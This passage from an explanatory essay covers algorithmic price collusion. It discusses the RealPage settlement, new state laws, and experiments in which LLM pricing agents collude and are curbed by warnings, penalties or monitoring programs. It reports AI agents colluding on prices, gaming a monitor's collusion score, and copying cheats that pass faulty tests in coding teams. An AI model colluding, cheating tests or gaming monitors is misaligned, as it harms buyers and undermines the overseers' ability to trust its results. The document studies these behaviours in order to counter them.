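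These terms cover pooled confidential data but not public prices. They would still allow a program that reads a competitor's advertised rents every hour and responds to each cut. Under the proposed Willow Bridge judgment, filed by the Justice Department (2026), information can still count as public if it requires a paid subscription. Because RealPage settled without a trial, the settlement leaves open whether a court would treat the shared use of such software as an agreement.

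### Too little or too much

California and New York both passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not. It bans both using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing others to adopt the price it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs start a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. As worded, the definition could include two shops that give rivals' public prices to the same language model, but they would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion. New York's law applies to housing and treats landlords as colluding if they knowingly let coordinating software set their rents.

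Some people think the law still reaches too little. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the RealPage settlement a green light for algorithmic price-fixing across the economy. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the deal fully resolves the problem. A more basic complaint, which no settlement about data can address, is that the law treats tacit collusion differently from an explicit agreement, although buyers lose as much from either at the same price. One traditional reason for the distinction is that nobody can replay a sales manager's decisions to find out why she kept her price high. Software removes that reason, because an authority with access to a pricing program can cut a rival's price in a simulation and see how the program responds. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed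 making certain pricing algorithms illegal on this basis, whether or not their owners had agreed on anything.

The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors when setting prices, because no sensible firm can do that. Matching a rival's price cut is also a normal part of competition, so a rule against reacting to rivals could discourage firms from following a cut. It could also protect the first firm that raises its price.

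The experiments give some support to both sides, but they also show why the rule is hard to write. A test based on price would catch Lee's four Gemini sellers, which got stuck at 3.00 and lost money as a result. A test that looks for punishment after a forced price cut would miss the seller that draws its prices at random, even though the buyer then pays far more than the good costs to make. It could also catch a fast online shop that lowers its price after a slow competitor's cut only because the lower price is now more profitable.

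An authority would probably have to examine the price, the response, and whether the owner could have set a more profitable price.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Changing the market may be easier than proving a case. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three remedies in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and the same profit and sales prompts. Each combination of prompt and remedy had seven runs of 300 periods, and the results are averages over the last 50 periods. The index below is the price-based version.

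| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Price index, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price (of 7) | Price, sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Random competitor | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 | 1.29 |

The only change was a warning to agents that somebody was monitoring the market. The warning more than halved the index under the profit prompt, but prices in six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive level.

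For the second remedy, the experimenter kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged. Each period, he multiplied this total by a chance of detection, which rose with the market price, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents never learned the formula and saw only their remaining profit. A search of their plans found no clear sign that they suspected a regulator, so fear of punishment can't explain the lower prices. The agents presumably noticed that high prices were no longer profitable. This makes the remedy closer to a tax on high prices than to a cartel fine, which a firm usually pays years later in one lump sum. A regulator would need to know the competitive price to calculate the penalty.

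The third remedy added a seller that drew its price at random around 1.47. An extra seller should lower prices even without collusion, and the competitive benchmark did fall, from 1.47 to about 1.38. That accounts for only about 0.09 of the 0.40 drop in prices under the profit prompt. The two agents priced below even the new benchmark, so low that each could have earned more by charging more. Buyers would welcome the lower prices, but using this remedy in a real market would require a business willing to sell at random prices.

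These results come from only seven runs of one model, and the published significance tests compare the two prompts with each other rather than comparing each remedy with no remedy. The ranking is plausible, but the exact effects could easily change in a larger experiment.

### A written ban and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with rules that carried penalties. Its market has two firms and two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the lower-cost product is different for each firm. A product's price is 100 minus half its total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, so that each makes 60 units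 of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800.

A purely selfish firm will give up this extra profit if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, $S$ the expected cost of the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ the gain from colluding. Here the gain is about 356 per round. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35 per cent of a round's profit, or 630 for a firm that earns 1,800, so it deters if it follows at least 56 per cent of the time. At the next level, 75 per cent, a chance of about 26 per cent is enough.

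Under the enforced rules, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division. It could issue a warning, then fines, then a temporary suspension, and firms could earn back their good standing. Both firms received a notice of their status in every round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each regime, 15 for each of six combinations of models. Severe market division occurred in 45 markets without rules, 40 with the written ban and 5 with enforced rules.

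On the study's scale from 0 to 4, the written ban lowered the average for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The CMA suggests that businesses put explicit anti-collusion constraints in the prompts of pricing agents. This takes little effort and may help with some models, but neither experiment supports relying on it.

Enforcement changed what the firms did, and the program took at least one action in 81 of the 90 markets. It is less clear how much buyers gained, because the score measures how far the firms specialise, not what buyers pay. Suppose each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, about the split that often appeared in the earlier experiment this one builds on. The score would count this as severe collusion, but total output would be 85 units of each product and the price would be 57.50, lower than in the competitive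 equilibrium. The published "profit excess" doesn't show how much buyers gained either, since the figures match a comparison of profit over a whole run with competitive profit in a single round.

The program fined firms using the same measures of specialisation as the final score, so firms could do well on the test by spreading their output, whatever happened to prices. The test would be more convincing if it based fines on one measure and judged success by another.

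### What cartels and honest groups both need

Rules of this kind depend on somebody seeing what the agents do. Enforcement among the agents themselves depends on this too, which creates a conflict for anyone who designs a market or a team. A shared log that helps traders avoid a partner who broke a promise also helps sellers find out who undercut them and helps programmers copy a forbidden shortcut. Removing the log hinders both the cartel and honest traders.

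**Hiding rivals' prices** should weaken the threat of punishment that holds a cartel together. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when one of two patient sellers could not see its rival's past prices. But the Q-learning programs of Calzolari and colleagues still captured about three quarters of the collusive gain when they saw only the market price. Programs that fail to learn properly can also reach high prices without seeing rivals' prices.

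Delay alone may do little to deter collusion. If sellers notice an undercut only after a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the textbook model's grim-trigger condition for collusion still holds for up to 21 equal sellers. The 12-month limit on RealPage's training data is therefore better understood as a way to keep current confidential information out of rents than to make undercutting profitable. Hiding prices from sellers is also difficult in practice, because customers need to see prices to compare them and a seller's agent can pose as a customer. If the market hides prices from both, sellers may face less competition than before. These points about hiding prices are inferences, not experimental results. In a team, hiding past actions would stop some copying but would also protect those who break promises.

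The evidence for **mixing models** is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Prices fell in one experiment when agents differed in patience, and buyers did better in a market with four different models than in most others, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no benefit from pairing different models. Without rules, their mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on the collusion scale, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. A mixed coding team might include an agent that refuses to cheat and reports the faulty test, but it might also include one that introduces a cheat the others would not have found alone. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

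**Removing memory** leaves sellers without the record they need to punish a price cut, and Calvano and colleagues' programs made only modest gains without memory. For cheating, the evidence is that a wipe works if the incentive is also removed. Cahyono's pairs learned to waive the rule again after a wipe while the reward continued. A wipe also erases the memory of who broke a promise, so it probably helps dishonest traders most when they can keep dealing with the same victims. It can't remove what agents share from training, so sellers that run on the same model may open at the same high price each time they restart, as Lee's Gemini sellers did.

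**Delaying acceptance** means holding a submission back until it passes a stricter check. This targets copied cheats and has little bearing on prices. Vaid's agents copied a cheat less often when an audit had reversed its acceptance, but most still copied it. This suggests that delaying acceptance is better than revoking it later. The delay is useful only if the later check is better than the first at telling cheats from honest solutions. Delaying cheats and honest solutions by the same amount of time would leave the growth factor of Hu and colleagues unchanged.

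When problems are hard, a waiting period deprives other agents of the few honest solutions that exist. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat that had no label, so other coders should probably not see a submission until the period ends. But a teammate's warning helped far more before a cheat was accepted than afterwards, and teammates can't object to code they haven't seen. One untested compromise would be to show pending submissions to a few reviewers who are not working on the same problem.
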